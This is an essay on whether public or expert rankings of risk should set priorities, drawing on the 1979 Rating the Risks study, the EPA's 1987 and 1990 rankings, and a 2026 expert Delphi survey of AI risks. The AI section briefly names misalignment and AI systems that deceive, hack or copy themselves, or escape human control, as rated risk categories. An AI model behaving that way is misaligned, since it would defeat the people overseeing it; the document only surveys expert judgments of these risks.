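# When the public and experts rank AI risks differently, whose priorities should govern

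## What it means to rank risks

Comparative risk assessment is the practice of comparing many different hazards, usually to decide which deserve attention first. It produces a risk ranking, which orders the hazards by how serious a group judges them to be. People with professional knowledge of the hazards often rank them differently from people without it. A government, regulator or company choosing which hazards to address first must then decide whose ranking to use. The US Environmental Protection Agency began to face this problem in 1987, and AI policymakers face it now.

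The best-known demonstration that the public and experts rank risks differently is *Rating the risks* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1979), which compared how 40 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, and 15 experts from around the United States who worked in risk assessment ranked 30 activities and technologies. The League members ranked nuclear power first and X-rays 22nd, while the experts ranked nuclear power 20th and X-rays 7th.

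*Rating the Risks* asked participants to consider the ways each item could kill, broadly enough that motor vehicle deaths included collisions with cyclists and pedestrians. Participants then ordered the items from least to most risky, gave the least risky a 10 and rated the rest in proportion. Under the instructions, a 12 meant 1.2 times as risky as the bottom item and a 200 meant 20 times. The famous ranks summarize those ratings but don't show how large the differences were. The gap between first and 20th place could be a hundredfold difference in perceived risk or a rather small one.

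For 25 of the 30 items, the researchers found technical estimates of how many Americans died from each per year. The experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with these estimates, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.62 for the League, 0.50 for students, and 0.56 for members of a local business and professional club. Slovic and colleagues concluded that the experts had taken "risk" to mean annual deaths, while the lay participants had understood it more broadly.

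Ignorance of the numbers cannot fully explain why lay people and experts rank risks differently. In *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, a later review, the same three psychologists reported that lay people can estimate annual deaths when asked, with results somewhat like the technical figures, but that their judgments of risk differ from their own death estimates. "Somewhat like" is generous. The technical estimate for smoking was 150,000 deaths a year, while the average guess was 6,900 from the League and 2,400 from the students, according to a US Department of Energy teaching page, *Lesson 2 Background Notes*. So lay participants were badly wrong about some major causes of death, and they were also judging a different quantity from the experts.

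The groups were small, and the lay participants were not a random sample of Americans. The lay groups also disagreed with each other, and the club members ranked nuclear power only eighth. The experts specialised in assessing risk, not in each of the 30 items. Hardly anyone has professional knowledge of both mountain climbing and food colouring, so any expert ranking of a long, mixed list relies partly on the judgment of generalists.

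### The basic terms

Part of the disagreement comes from vocabulary. The *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* (Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2018) defines a hazard as a source of risk whose potential consequences relate to harm. Toxic chemicals and pathogens are hazards. Risk also takes into account how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. The committee that wrote the glossary for the field's professional society considered a single definition of risk unrealistic, so it listed seven. One combines how uncertain an activity's consequences are with how severely they would affect the things people care about.

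To put hazards in order, analysts usually need a number, and the commonest is expected harm: the probability of each outcome multiplied by its harm, summed over the outcomes. Take two invented hazards. One kills 100 people every year, one at a time. The other kills nobody in most years, but in any given year it has a 1 in 100 chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people and a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that kills 50,000. Its expected harm is

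0.01 × 1,000 + 0.001 × 50,000 = 10 + 50 = 60 deaths a year.

The risk that kills steadily ranks higher, at 100. But if the chance of the largest accident is really 1 in 500, the other risk's sum rises to 110 and the order reverses. Nobody has seen either accident happen, and we could not have used statistics to distinguish the two probabilities.

The order can also flip with no change in the facts. Some analysts have proposed counting an accident that kills N people as N raised to a power slightly above 1, so that one large accident outweighs many small ones with the same total deaths. With a power of 1.1, the steady hazard stays at 100 and the rare one rises from 60 to about 167. The power is a weight, which is how much one feature of a risk counts in the overall judgment, and death records cannot determine its correct value. Slovic and colleagues point out that because safety budgets are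 limited, extra effort against large accidents leaves more risk from small ones. They also doubted that any formula based on deaths alone would be adequate, since the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor caused no immediate deaths and still disrupted the whole nuclear industry.

Expected harm is one of several ways to describe risk. Aven and colleagues say that none of the usual measures is "risk itself". In their view, expected consequences can be informative about large populations and about the risk to an individual, "but not otherwise".

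A ranking also depends on which protections the ranker assumes are in place. Suppose the figures for the rare hazard assume that its safety systems are running, and that without them the chance of the largest accident would be 1 in 100. Expected harm without them would then be 510 deaths a year rather than 60. The 60 is the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after existing controls. Death statistics generally measure residual risk, because they count the deaths that occur despite inspectors, licences and seat belts. A hazard may therefore rank low because someone is spending a great deal to control it, in which case its low rank is no reason to cut that spending.

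Controls can even increase the harm they were meant to reduce. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the example of dams and levees, which make floods rarer but encourage people to build on the flood plain. The remaining floods then destroy so much more that the average yearly loss is higher than before the dams were built.

### From a ranking to a decision

A priority is a decision to give a risk attention, money or rules before others. Some scientists have recommended taking priorities directly from a ranking. The physicist Bernard Cohen and a co-author, I. Lee, ranked hazards in 1979 by how much each shortens life expectancy, and held that, to some approximation, the result "should be society's order of priorities". They complained that several very large problems received little attention, while items near the bottom, especially those involving radiation,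 received a great deal.

Slovic and colleagues disagreed, writing, "Comparing hazards is not a decision-making procedure." No particular conclusion follows from learning, say, that an hour on a motorcycle is about as dangerous as an hour of being 75 years old. A table from the same period, by Richard Wilson, illustrates this better than he intended. It lists activities that each raise the chance of death by one in a million, including eating 40 tablespoons of peanut butter, which may carry a mould toxin that causes liver cancer, and a two-month holiday in Denver for a New Yorker, who receives more cosmic radiation there. The risks are equal in size, but food inspectors can reduce the risk from mouldy peanuts, while no agency can do anything about cosmic rays. Priorities also depend on cost, how easily a risk can be reduced and who gets the benefits, and a list ordered by size leaves these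 out.

People who campaign to raise awareness of climate change, pandemics and AI also treat the size of a risk as if it determined its priority. They assume that voters would give these issues greater priority if they understood the possible damage. Friedman, who studies why Americans' priorities for reducing risks so often seem unrelated to the danger, observes that many scholars likewise blame misperception. Better understanding may change voters' priorities, but a voter could accept every estimate the campaigners give and still put another problem first, because it is cheaper to fix or because its victims never agreed to run the risk.

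US regulators have a standard way of separating the two questions. *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, a 1983 report by a committee of the US National Academies, divides the basis of regulatory action into two elements. The report is known as the Red Book. The first element, risk assessment, estimates harm. Its goal, according to the National Academies, is to describe as accurately as possible how changes in exposure to a hazardous substance affect health. The second, risk management, is the choice of what to do. Officials weigh the health consequences against the regulation's other effects and openly make value judgments.

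The assessment half has four steps, which the National Academies restated in a later report. For a chemical such as formaldehyde, analysts first determine whether exposure can increase the rate of some illness (hazard identification). They then estimate how the effect grows with the dose (dose-response assessment) and how much of the chemical people actually encounter (exposure assessment). Finally, they combine the results to estimate how much illness to expect (risk characterization). Deciding whether to ban formaldehyde, tax it or label it belongs to the management half.

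If the line held, it would suggest that experts should assess risks and elected officials or the public should decide what to do about them. Critics doubt that it holds. The Mercatus Center (2012), a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, argued that the distinction "has become thoroughly blurred" in practice because assessors build policy choices into their estimates, which biases the benefit-cost analyses based on them. It wanted to make the assessments objective again. Slovic and colleagues doubted that this was possible. They regarded assessment as inherently subjective, because somebody has to decide how to structure the problem and which consequences to consider.

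Value judgments are harder to avoid when ranking different risks than when assessing a single chemical. An analyst can estimate how many cancers formaldehyde causes without deciding how bad a cancer is compared with a flooded wetland or a stolen identity, but ranking the three requires that decision. A ranking of unlike harms therefore contains value judgments even before officials decide how to act on it, and treating it as a purely technical job for experts leaves those judgments to them as well.

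People give three answers to the question of whose priorities should govern. The first is that experts' rankings should, because the people who know the hazards best will prevent the most harm with a given budget. The second is that the public's rankings should, because the public bears the risks and experts have no special authority over the values involved. The third is that experts and lay people should study the same evidence and produce a ranking together. Slovic and colleagues leaned towards the third answer in 1980, but they treated the claim that both groups are necessary participants as a premise rather than a conclusion.

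### Why the question matters for AI

Nobody can work on every AI risk at once, because research budgets are limited, agencies have few staff who understand the technology, and a legislature can pass only so many laws in a session. A committee that spends months on a bill about faked images of candidates has less time for a bill on testing whether models can help people make biological weapons. Somebody's ranking, written or not, determines which risks get attention.

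Expert ratings of AI risks are also harder to check than the 1979 ratings. The 1979 experts looked accurate because their ratings matched the death figures, which for commercial aviation or handguns came from counting known victims. Some harms from AI can be counted in a similar way, such as money lost to fraud with cloned voices. But there is no record of past catastrophes in which an AI system escaped human control, so we can't calculate how often they happen. An expert may still judge such a risk better than a lay person does, but that claim needs support from something other than agreement with statistics.

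Around 1980, nuclear power and genetic engineering were so new that assessors had to rely on theoretical analyses, Slovic and colleagues wrote. These included fault trees, which are diagrams of the ways a system can fail. The Reactor Safety Study, a large US government assessment from 1975, concluded that the worst credible reactor accident would promptly kill 3,300 people. With 100 reactors running, it put the odds against such an accident in the next year at about 2,000,000 to 1, according to *Rating the Risks*. That averages to roughly one prompt death every 600 years. In 1978, official reviewers praised the study's advances but were certain that it had understated its margins of error, though they could not say by how much.

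An experiment on car failures suggests how such errors arise. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed students a fault tree of reasons why a car fails to start and asked what share of failures belonged under each branch, including one for "all other problems". For some students, the researchers removed the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief. Students who noticed the omissions should have assigned about 47 percent of failures to "all other problems", but on average the group assigned only 14 percent. Professional mechanics with around 15 years of experience assigned 22 percent, when the full tree implied 44. A garage could discover the missing causes from its repair records, but there are no such records for the more extreme AI risks, and nobody has a complete list of what could go wrong.

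## How the US Environmental Protection Agency compared expert and public rankings

By the mid-1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had made good progress against visible pollution, such as soot from smokestacks and raw sewage in rivers. Radon in basements, carbon dioxide in the atmosphere and chemicals in groundwater were harder to judge and even harder to compare. In 1986 Lee Thomas, who ran the agency, commissioned a study to find out which problems still posed the greatest risks. The agency published it in 1987 as *Unfinished Business*.

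EPA had seldom made such comparisons. Morgenstern (1987), who directed the agency's Office of Policy Analysis, explained why in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems*. EPA administered nine major statutes, some of which specified what it had to do and by when. It didn't have enough money to meet all these requirements, and the statutes gave no guidance on which to drop. Nobody accepted more important work as an excuse for a missed deadline. Each programme therefore set its own priorities, and hardly anyone asked whether money for landfills would do more good if spent on air pollution.

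### How the task force made its rankings

About 75 career managers and experts from all of EPA's programmes worked on the study for about nine months. They divided the agency's field into 31 problems, mostly along the lines of existing programmes and laws. These included pesticide residues on food, abandoned hazardous waste sites, and some problems over which EPA had little or no legal authority, such as indoor air pollution.

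Four work groups each ranked the problems by one type of harm: cancer, other damage to health, ecological damage, or what the agency called welfare effects, such as damaged crops and buildings or poor visibility. No one weighed the types of harm against each other or combined the four rankings.

All four groups ranked residual risk, the risk that remained under existing controls. This suited the study's focus on remaining problems but limited how EPA could use the rankings. Morgenstern acknowledged that the agency could use them to identify where more effort might help, but not to predict what would happen if it cut an existing programme.

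The task force also ignored how easily each risk could be reduced, what benefits came from the activities that caused it, and whether EPA had a legal or public mandate to act. It left out qualities of a risk that matter to many people, such as whether those exposed had chosen it and whether it fell on them unfairly. Morgenstern explained that the task force did not ask which risks EPA could control because leaving this out made the project more manageable and "less threatening to participants", who were comparing their own programmes with their colleagues'.

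According to its report, the cancer group consisted of senior managers and technical staff, chosen largely because they knew the methods of cancer risk assessment. They summarised EPA's existing estimates on data sheets and did no new research. They then met to discuss the estimates and sorted the problems into five categories of decreasing risk. After agreeing on the categories, they ranked the problems within each one, circulated the results and revised them. They left two problems unranked to avoid counting the same cancers twice.

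The data on the sheets were not good enough for the group to rank the risks from them alone. For example, it tied workers' exposure to chemicals for first place with indoor radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into homes from the ground. Radon was estimated to cause 5,000 to 20,000 lung cancers a year. The workplace estimate was about 250 cancers a year, but it covered only four substances. Workers could encounter more than 20,000 substances, and the group judged that the rest made up the difference.

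Abandoned hazardous waste sites ranked eighth, although the estimate for them, just over 1,000 cancers a year, was four times the workplace figure. That estimate was mostly extrapolated from 35 sites EPA had studied to about 25,000 nationwide, and equals roughly one cancer per site every 25 years. Active hazardous waste sites ranked 13th, with probably fewer than 100 cancers a year in total.

The way the group defined the problems also affected their ranks. Most of the risk from abandoned sites came from people drinking contaminated groundwater, yet drinking water ranked one place lower. EPA had based its drinking water estimate on contaminants that surveys found in public supplies, but had projected contamination from the waste sites using the small sample. If the group had counted all cancers from contaminated groundwater as a drinking water problem, drinking water would have looked worse.

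The group wrote that its ranking "cannot be defended purely on scientific grounds" and that different members might have reached somewhat different conclusions, though it didn't expect the order to change dramatically. Morgenstern reported that many of the scientists were at first very disturbed by the leaps of judgment but felt satisfied by the end. Their satisfaction is weak evidence that the ranking was right. In the 1979 study of 30 hazards, researchers could check the experts' ratings of most hazards against death statistics, but nobody had counted the victims of most of EPA's 31 problems, so most of the group's ranking couldn't be checked that way.

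No problem ranked high for all four types of harm or low for all four. The cancer group put global warming in its bottom category because its members knew of no way for warming to cause cancer, while the ecological and welfare groups ranked it high. Indoor radon ranked high for health and low for ecology and welfare. Any claim that EPA's experts ranked global warming above or below radon therefore depends on a judgment about how much each type of harm counts.

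### The comparison with the polls

The American public's list of 15 environmental problems came from polls the Roper Organization conducted between 1984 and 1986. Frederick Allen, a member of the task force, compared it with the task force's results in *Environmental Risk*, the November 1987 special issue of the agency's magazine, EPA Journal. The table below shows where the two lists agreed and where they ranked problems in opposite ways.

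| Problem | EPA task force | Public | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor air pollution | High to medium overall | High (4th) | Agreement |
| Water pollution | High for ecology and welfare, low for health | High (2nd) | Partial agreement |
| Oil spills | Medium to low | Medium (5th) | Agreement |
| Genetic engineering | Medium to low | Low (12th) | Agreement |
| Hazardous waste | Medium to low | High (1st) | Reversal |
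| Chemical plant accidents | Medium to low | High (3rd) | Reversal |
| Indoor air pollution | High for health | Low (10th) | Reversal |
| Chemicals in consumer products | High for health | Low (11th) | Reversal |
| Global warming | High for ecology and welfare, low for health | Low (15th) | Reversal |

*Environmental Protection* (1991), a report by GAO, Congress's auditing agency, reproduced several of these contrasts and warned that the two rankings were not directly comparable. Roper asked respondents how serious they thought a problem was, without telling them to assume current controls or to consider cancer separately from damage to forests. The categories also differed, with Roper using a single item for water pollution where EPA had several.

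EPA officials summarised the expert results differently from one another. EPA Journal listed accidental releases of toxic chemicals as a medium or low risk, while Morgenstern put them among the relatively high-risk problems that the agency was neglecting. This casts some doubt on the reversal for chemical plant accidents. The reversals for hazardous waste and global warming, which were at opposite ends of the public's list, are harder to dismiss.

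Of the people Roper polled, 76 percent called chemical waste disposal a "most serious" environmental problem, and the same share wanted more regulation of industrial toxic waste. But only 36 percent knew of toxic waste problems in their own communities, and only 16 percent thought toxic waste was near enough to their homes to threaten their health.

Allen took this as a sign that the public understood that hazardous waste was a problem only in some places. The figures also count against his claim that experts usually think about society as a whole while lay people think about their personal risk. If the same people answered both questions, at least 60 percent of them called chemical waste a most serious problem without feeling threatened by it themselves. They may have been worried about other people's neighbourhoods or repeating what they had seen on the news. The percentages don't show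 which, but neither explanation fits a public that ranks hazards by personal danger.

### Which list the agency was following

EPA's priorities matched the public's list better than the experts'. The agency put a lot of effort into active and abandoned hazardous waste sites, underground storage tanks and municipal landfills, which the task force considered medium or low risks. It did little about radon and other indoor air pollution, the ozone layer, global warming, pesticides, consumer products or chemicals in the workplace. *EPA Staff Ranks Environmental Problems According to Danger* (1987), an item in the environmental group newsletter Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, reported in its headline that the staff had found the agency "missing the boat".

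The task force called the mismatch "not necessarily inappropriate" because EPA's existing efforts might be what kept some of the risks low, such as those from industrial discharges into rivers. That explanation didn't fit hazardous waste, because, as Morgenstern noted, the current risks from waste appeared low even where little past effort had gone into controlling them.

The mismatch more likely arose because people told Congress what worried them, Congress passed laws about it, and EPA spent its money carrying out those laws. The agency's scientific advisers later gave this explanation. The polls don't prove it, since the laws may also have shaped what worried people. Congress had created Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up abandoned waste sites, in 1980, for example, and several years of news about the clean-ups could have helped keep chemical waste at the top of the public's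 list.

The task force didn't say what EPA's priorities should be. Allen wrote that policymakers also had to consider legislation, economics, technology and what the public wanted, and the cancer report warned against treating its ranking as a list of regulatory priorities. Thomas expected comparative risk to play a growing part in budget decisions, but said it couldn't be the only factor and that EPA should keep in mind the qualities of risk that the study had left out.

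Morgenstern went further than the task force. He strongly suspected that EPA should move resources towards the risks that ranked high but received little effort, though he admitted that nobody had done the analysis to support this. He assumed that each programme takes its most cost-effective steps first, so an extra dollar does less in an old programme than in a new one. He also assumed that the first steps against any large risk are very cost-effective in absolute terms.

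The second assumption is the doubtful one. EPA had little power to regulate four of the six problems in the cancer group's top category. Other federal agencies had the main responsibility for workplaces and consumer products, and conventional regulation doesn't suit radon or tobacco smoke in private homes. Morgenstern replied to this kind of worry by pointing to low-cost first steps such as research, public education and drafting new laws. But the value of those steps depends on whether homeowners then test for radon and fix their basements, which a ranking by size of risk doesn't measure.

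### Reducing Risk

William Reilly, who took over EPA in early 1989, asked the agency's Science Advisory Board to review the 1987 study. The board set up a committee of 39 scientists, engineers and managers from universities, state governments, industry and public interest groups. Its members included a toxicologist from the Environmental Defense Fund and executives from General Motors and Browning-Ferris, a waste company. The members came from outside EPA, but Allen, who had served on the 1987 task force, coordinated the project's staff. The committee held twelve public meetings and published its findings in *Reducing Risk* in September 1990.

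The committee praised EPA's courage in making the first comparison but found many faults in it. The 31 problems mixed pollutants, sources of pollution and groups of victims, so it was awkward to compare, for example, oil spills, which are a source, with workers, who are potential victims. The task force had followed the agency's own programmes and therefore missed habitat destruction and species loss. The health subcommittee also questioned whether anyone could rank health risks accurately with the data then available.

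Reilly had asked for two combined rankings, to the extent possible, one of all health risks and another of ecological and welfare risks. The health experts declined to rank the risks, but named the four areas with the strongest evidence of relatively high risk: outdoor air pollution, workers' exposure to chemicals, indoor pollution and contaminated drinking water. The ecology and welfare experts sorted problems into three groups without ranking them inside each group. They placed climate change, ozone depletion, habitat destruction and species loss in the highest group, and oil spills and groundwater pollution in the lowest.

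A second set of experts, working with a different list, broadly agreed with the first about global warming and indoor air, which is some reassurance that the 1987 results did not merely reflect who took part. But the two groups relied on much of the same thin evidence, and the second group started from the first group's report.

The committee made ten recommendations. It wanted EPA to take ecological damage as seriously as damage to health, collect better data, use risk in its planning and budgets, and rely more on preventing pollution and on market incentives. The most important recommendation for setting priorities was the first, that EPA should target its efforts "on the basis of opportunities for the greatest risk reduction".

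The committee's rule differs from working on the largest risks first. Suppose $10 million could save five people from a problem that kills 1,000 a year, or 20 people from a problem that kills 100. The rule favours spending on the second problem, even though the first ranks higher by size. To apply the rule, EPA needed to know the cost and effectiveness of each available measure, which neither study had estimated across all the problems. The report was also inconsistent about the rule, stating elsewhere that resources "must be aimed at those environmental problems that pose the greatest risks".

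The committee gave the public a larger role than its reputation for science-based priorities might suggest. It blamed public concern for steering money away from the greatest risks and wanted EPA to improve people's understanding. But it also thought that values would always influence rankings, and should, and that public perceptions included ideas of justice and equity that government had a duty to protect. In its ninth recommendation, the committee called for broad public participation in ranking environmental risks. It also urged EPA to support states that wanted to assess risks themselves, and citizens and experts went on to rank risks together in many state projects.

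### How far budgets and laws moved

Reilly embraced the report. In *Aiming Before We Shoot*, the speech in which he released it, he called for a national debate on how a developed country could use its resources to do the most good for human health and the planet (Reilly, 1990). The following spring, the agency's magazine devoted an issue to the argument, which opened with the question of whether Congress and EPA should rely more on science in setting priorities (EPA Journal, 1991).

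EPA quickly changed its internal procedures. According to GAO, it assessed each proposed change to its 1991 budget by how much risk reduction would be gained or lost. It also began reviewing its spending every quarter to find areas that might need extra funds. These steps applied to marginal changes in the budget. EPA could move up to $1 million between parts of the same appropriation without formal approval from Congress, when its operating budget, adjusted for inflation, was $1.7 billion. That budget was no larger than in 1979, although Congress had given the agency many new duties since then.

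The laws were a greater obstacle. EPA worked under about a dozen statutes, with different and sometimes conflicting standards for acceptable risk. The Conservation Foundation, an environmental research organisation, had drafted a single law to replace them, with one standard of "unreasonable risk" for all kinds of pollution. In 1990, bills in both houses of Congress would have made EPA a cabinet department and set up a commission to study reforms to the statutes, but neither became law. A similar bill cleared a Senate committee in the next Congress, but Congress never passed a unified statute.

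The biggest new environmental law of the period, the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990, dealt with a problem on which experts and the public already agreed. An economist cited by GAO estimated that the amendments would likely add $29 billion to $36 billion a year to the cost of controlling air pollution. Congress passed them within weeks of the committee's report, after its own long debate, so the report can't have had much influence on them.

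Meanwhile, under the laws in force, EPA expected the country's yearly spending on Superfund and related hazardous waste clean-ups to grow nearly twelvefold, from $683 million in 1987 to more than $8 billion in 2000, in 1986 dollars. It expected total spending on pollution control to nearly double. The clean-up projections included costs to companies and other federal agencies. They show how much spending Congress had already committed the country to before anybody discussed relative risk.

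The clean-ups continued, with construction work finished at 61 to 88 Superfund sites in every year from 1992 to 2000, according to figures compiled by two advocacy groups, the Center for American Progress and Center for Progressive Reform (2006). The number fell to 47 in 2001 and about 40 a year by 2005. The special taxes that had paid for much of Superfund expired in 1995 and the programme was running short of money, so the fall should not be read as a delayed effect of the expert ranking.

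On this evidence, two expert reports and a sympathetic administrator changed how EPA prepared its budget but had little visible effect on the laws that determined most of that budget.

### The two rankings in hindsight

The experts look right about global warming, which the public had ranked last of 15 problems. The World Meteorological Organization later reported that 2024 was the first calendar year more than 1.5°C warmer than the 1850 to 1900 average, and few people who study the environment would now rank global warming below strip-mining waste, as Roper's respondents did. Allen guessed in EPA Journal that the public would rank it much higher once more people knew about it. He thought they had overlooked it because its consequences were far in the future and it had so many causes that there was nobody obvious to blame.

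The 1987 task force ranked climate change high because of its enormous potential consequences for the whole world. The experts didn't count victims or calculate expected harm, since the data would not have supported either. In 1990, the EPA Science Advisory Board argued that some problems deserve a high rank even when the evidence is incomplete, because they affect so many people and take so long to reverse. It compared early action to an insurance premium. This rule is sensible, and the public might well have agreed with it, but it includes a judgment about how cautious to be that climate science alone can't supply.

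Hazardous waste is a harder test because the answer depends on which harm we count and for whom. On cancer, the later evidence supports the experts. James Hamilton and Kip Viscusi (1999), in *How Costly Is "Clean"?*, used EPA's own risk assessments to examine a sample of 150 Superfund sites. At most sites, they expected the clean-up to prevent fewer than 0.1 cases of cancer. The cost per case prevented was more than $100 million at most sites. Many other health measures save lives for far less, so someone who cares only about preventing as many cancers as possible should have spent much of this money elsewhere.

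Superfund sites raised concerns besides cancer, including birth defects. In *Superfund Cleanups and Infant Health*, Janet Currie, Michael Greenstone and Enrico Moretti (2011) studied births in five large states between 1989 and 2003. They compared mothers living within two kilometres of a Superfund site with those living two to five kilometres away, before and after the clean-up. Area-wide changes, such as better local hospitals, should have affected both groups. Living close to a site before its clean-up was associated with a 20 to 25 percent higher risk of birth defects.

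That is a large effect for the families concerned, but the outcome is uncommon. If 100 babies in every 10,000 would otherwise have a recorded birth defect, an increase of that size would add another 20 to 25. The study also does not establish whether the clean-ups were worth their cost, or whether EPA would have prevented more harm by spending the same money on indoor air.

The finding exposes a weakness in the 1987 rankings. Birth defects belonged to the group that assessed health effects other than cancer, and Morgenstern had written that no generally accepted method existed for assessing those. The cancer group ranked problems by the total number of cases nationwide. It noted that the risk to individuals near abandoned sites could be very high, but considered estimating how many people faced such risks beyond the project's scope. Even if every number in the cancer ranking was correct,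 hazardous waste could be a modest problem nationally but a serious one near a site, so a family living a kilometre away had good reason to want the site cleaned up.

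## How experts rank the risks of AI

The EPA task force never weighed cancer against damaged forests, so it finished with four separate rankings. Saeri, Graham and colleagues put every kind of harm from AI on one scale in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026. They asked 272 experts from 37 countries how much harm each of 24 AI risks might do over the next five years. Few earlier surveys had compared AI risks with one another, since most asked about the danger from AI as a whole.

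To qualify as an expert, a person needed at least two years in a relevant role, such as one in AI governance or at an AI research lab, or three substantial research contributions on AI risk. The 24 risks came from a catalogue that groups most of the 1,725 risks listed in 74 earlier frameworks. They range from toxic content and loss of privacy to misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals that conflict with those of the people who design or use them.

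The researchers ran a Delphi study, a survey that experts answer anonymously over several rounds. This format lets experts learn from each other without deferring to the most eminent among them. In September 2025 the experts gave their first ratings, with optional reasons. In October and again in November they saw how the others had answered, read their comments and could change their own ratings. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. The later surveys came with each expert's previous answers filled in, which saved time but also made it easiest to leave them unchanged.

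### From probabilities to a score

For each risk, experts divided 100 points of probability among five levels of harm. The researchers defined each level for ten kinds of harm, three of which appear below.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None to minor violations |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
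| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

MIT FutureTech, which ran the study with the University of Queensland, told experts to use the highest level that applied if a risk could do several kinds of harm. A risk could therefore count as catastrophic without killing anyone.

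To get a severity score, the researchers multiplied the number of each level by its probability and added the results. One expert gave unfair discrimination by AI a 70 percent chance of substantial harm and a 30 percent chance of severe harm, which makes a score of

0.70 × 3 + 0.30 × 4 = 2.1 + 1.2 = 3.3.

Another expert could reach the same score of 3.3 by assigning a 20 percent chance to catastrophic harm, 20 percent to severe, 30 percent to substantial and 30 percent to minor, even though the first expert sees no chance of a catastrophe.

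The score also doesn't measure expected harm, because each step up the scale adds one point even though the harm grows enormously. If an expert moves one percentage point of probability from an accident that kills 99 people to one that kills a million, the score rises by 0.01, while expected deaths rise by about 10,000.

### The results

Experts rated each risk under two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no new safeguards specific to AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These five risks had the highest average severity under business as usual:

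| Risk | What it covers | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | AI systems able to deceive, hack, design weapons or spread copies of themselves | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | Developers or states racing ahead and releasing unsafe systems | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | People using AI to hack, build weapons or cause mass harm | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
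| Power centralisation | Power and wealth concentrating among those who control AI | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | AI systems unintentionally producing or spreading falsehoods | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. With mitigations, five risks stayed above 10 percent, three at 12 percent (dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm) and two at 11 percent (power centralisation, and inequality and unemployment). All 24 remained above 5 percent.

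These figures should not be combined into an overall probability, because the risks are not independent. If an AI system helped someone make a biological weapon, that single event could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the press release for the study, warns against calculating any such total. Treating the risks as independent would give a misleading result: eighteen risks at 10 percent each would make at least one catastrophe about 85 percent likely.

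Some categories are causes of harm rather than harms themselves. One expert put the chance of catastrophe from governance failure at 40 percent because it leads directly to other harms, such as unsafe deployment. Another thought a lack of transparency had no serious effects of its own because the resulting harms belonged in other categories. The EPA's advisers found the same problem with the agency's 1987 list, which mixed pollutants, their sources and their victims.

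### How the order depends on the question

The five risks in the table have the highest mean severity, but Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) presented them as the most likely to end in catastrophe. Misalignment and governance failure are not among them, although their chances of catastrophe, about 17 and 14 percent, exceed the 12.8 percent for false information. A $100 billion loss with no deaths would have met the threshold for catastrophe, but Axios described the leading risks as ones that "could kill millions".

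The mistake is easy to make because the researchers rank the risks in more than one way. MIT FutureTech's *Delphi findings*, a web page of charts, sorts the risks by their chance of catastrophe by default, but visitors can choose to sort them by mean severity.

False information scores almost as high as dangerous capabilities because experts expected it to do more harm in the cases where no catastrophe happens. Without the catastrophic outcomes, false information averages about 3.2 and dangerous capabilities about 3.1, and the ranking of all five risks is the exact reverse of their ranking by chance of catastrophe. The differences are tiny, and a near tie in the overall scores makes a reversal like this almost inevitable. Still, a ministry that mainly wants to prevent the worst outcomes and one that mainly wants to reduce everyday harm could draw opposite priorities from the same answers.

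Precautions change the ranking again. Environmental harm is outside the top five for severity, but it ties for the highest chance of catastrophe once everyone has taken sensible precautions. Precautions cut the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics between developers by more than half. An agency following the EPA advisers' rule of seeking the greatest risk reduction might therefore start with competitive dynamics.

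But the study can't support that choice by itself. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask what any measure would cost or whether it would work, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies when they read "pragmatic mitigations". They kept the description short because they feared more detail, such as a percentage of GDP, would anchor the answers. They also note that risks with high starting scores had more room to fall.

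The researchers separately asked all the experts to pick the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 percent, followed by power centralisation (23.5 percent), large-scale disinformation and surveillance (22.1 percent), and dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared reality (21.6 percent each). Random picks would have given each risk 12.5 percent, so the experts shared some concerns, but nearly three-quarters of them did not pick even the top risk.

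Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence and misplaced trust, ranked 8th among these concerns but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside an expert's own field may have stood out more, or that experts cared about things the severity scale didn't fully capture. The second explanation is plausible for overreliance. One expert feared a silent, self-reinforcing loss of human judgment, which none of the scale's ten kinds of harm describes well.

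### Whether the order is meaningful

The 95 percent intervals in the table show how much the averages might have varied with a different sample of similar experts. The intervals for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks nearly coincide, so the half-point difference between their averages doesn't show which risk experts rank higher. The intervals for dangerous capabilities and false information barely overlap, and the 8.7-point gap between their averages would be unlikely to arise by chance alone.

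The severity scores are much closer together. First and fifth place differ by only 0.05 on a scale of 1 to 5, while mitigations lowered every risk's score by at least seven times that much. Dangerous capabilities scored 3.49 and power centralisation 3.47, a difference that would be a poor reason to fund work on the first ahead of the second.

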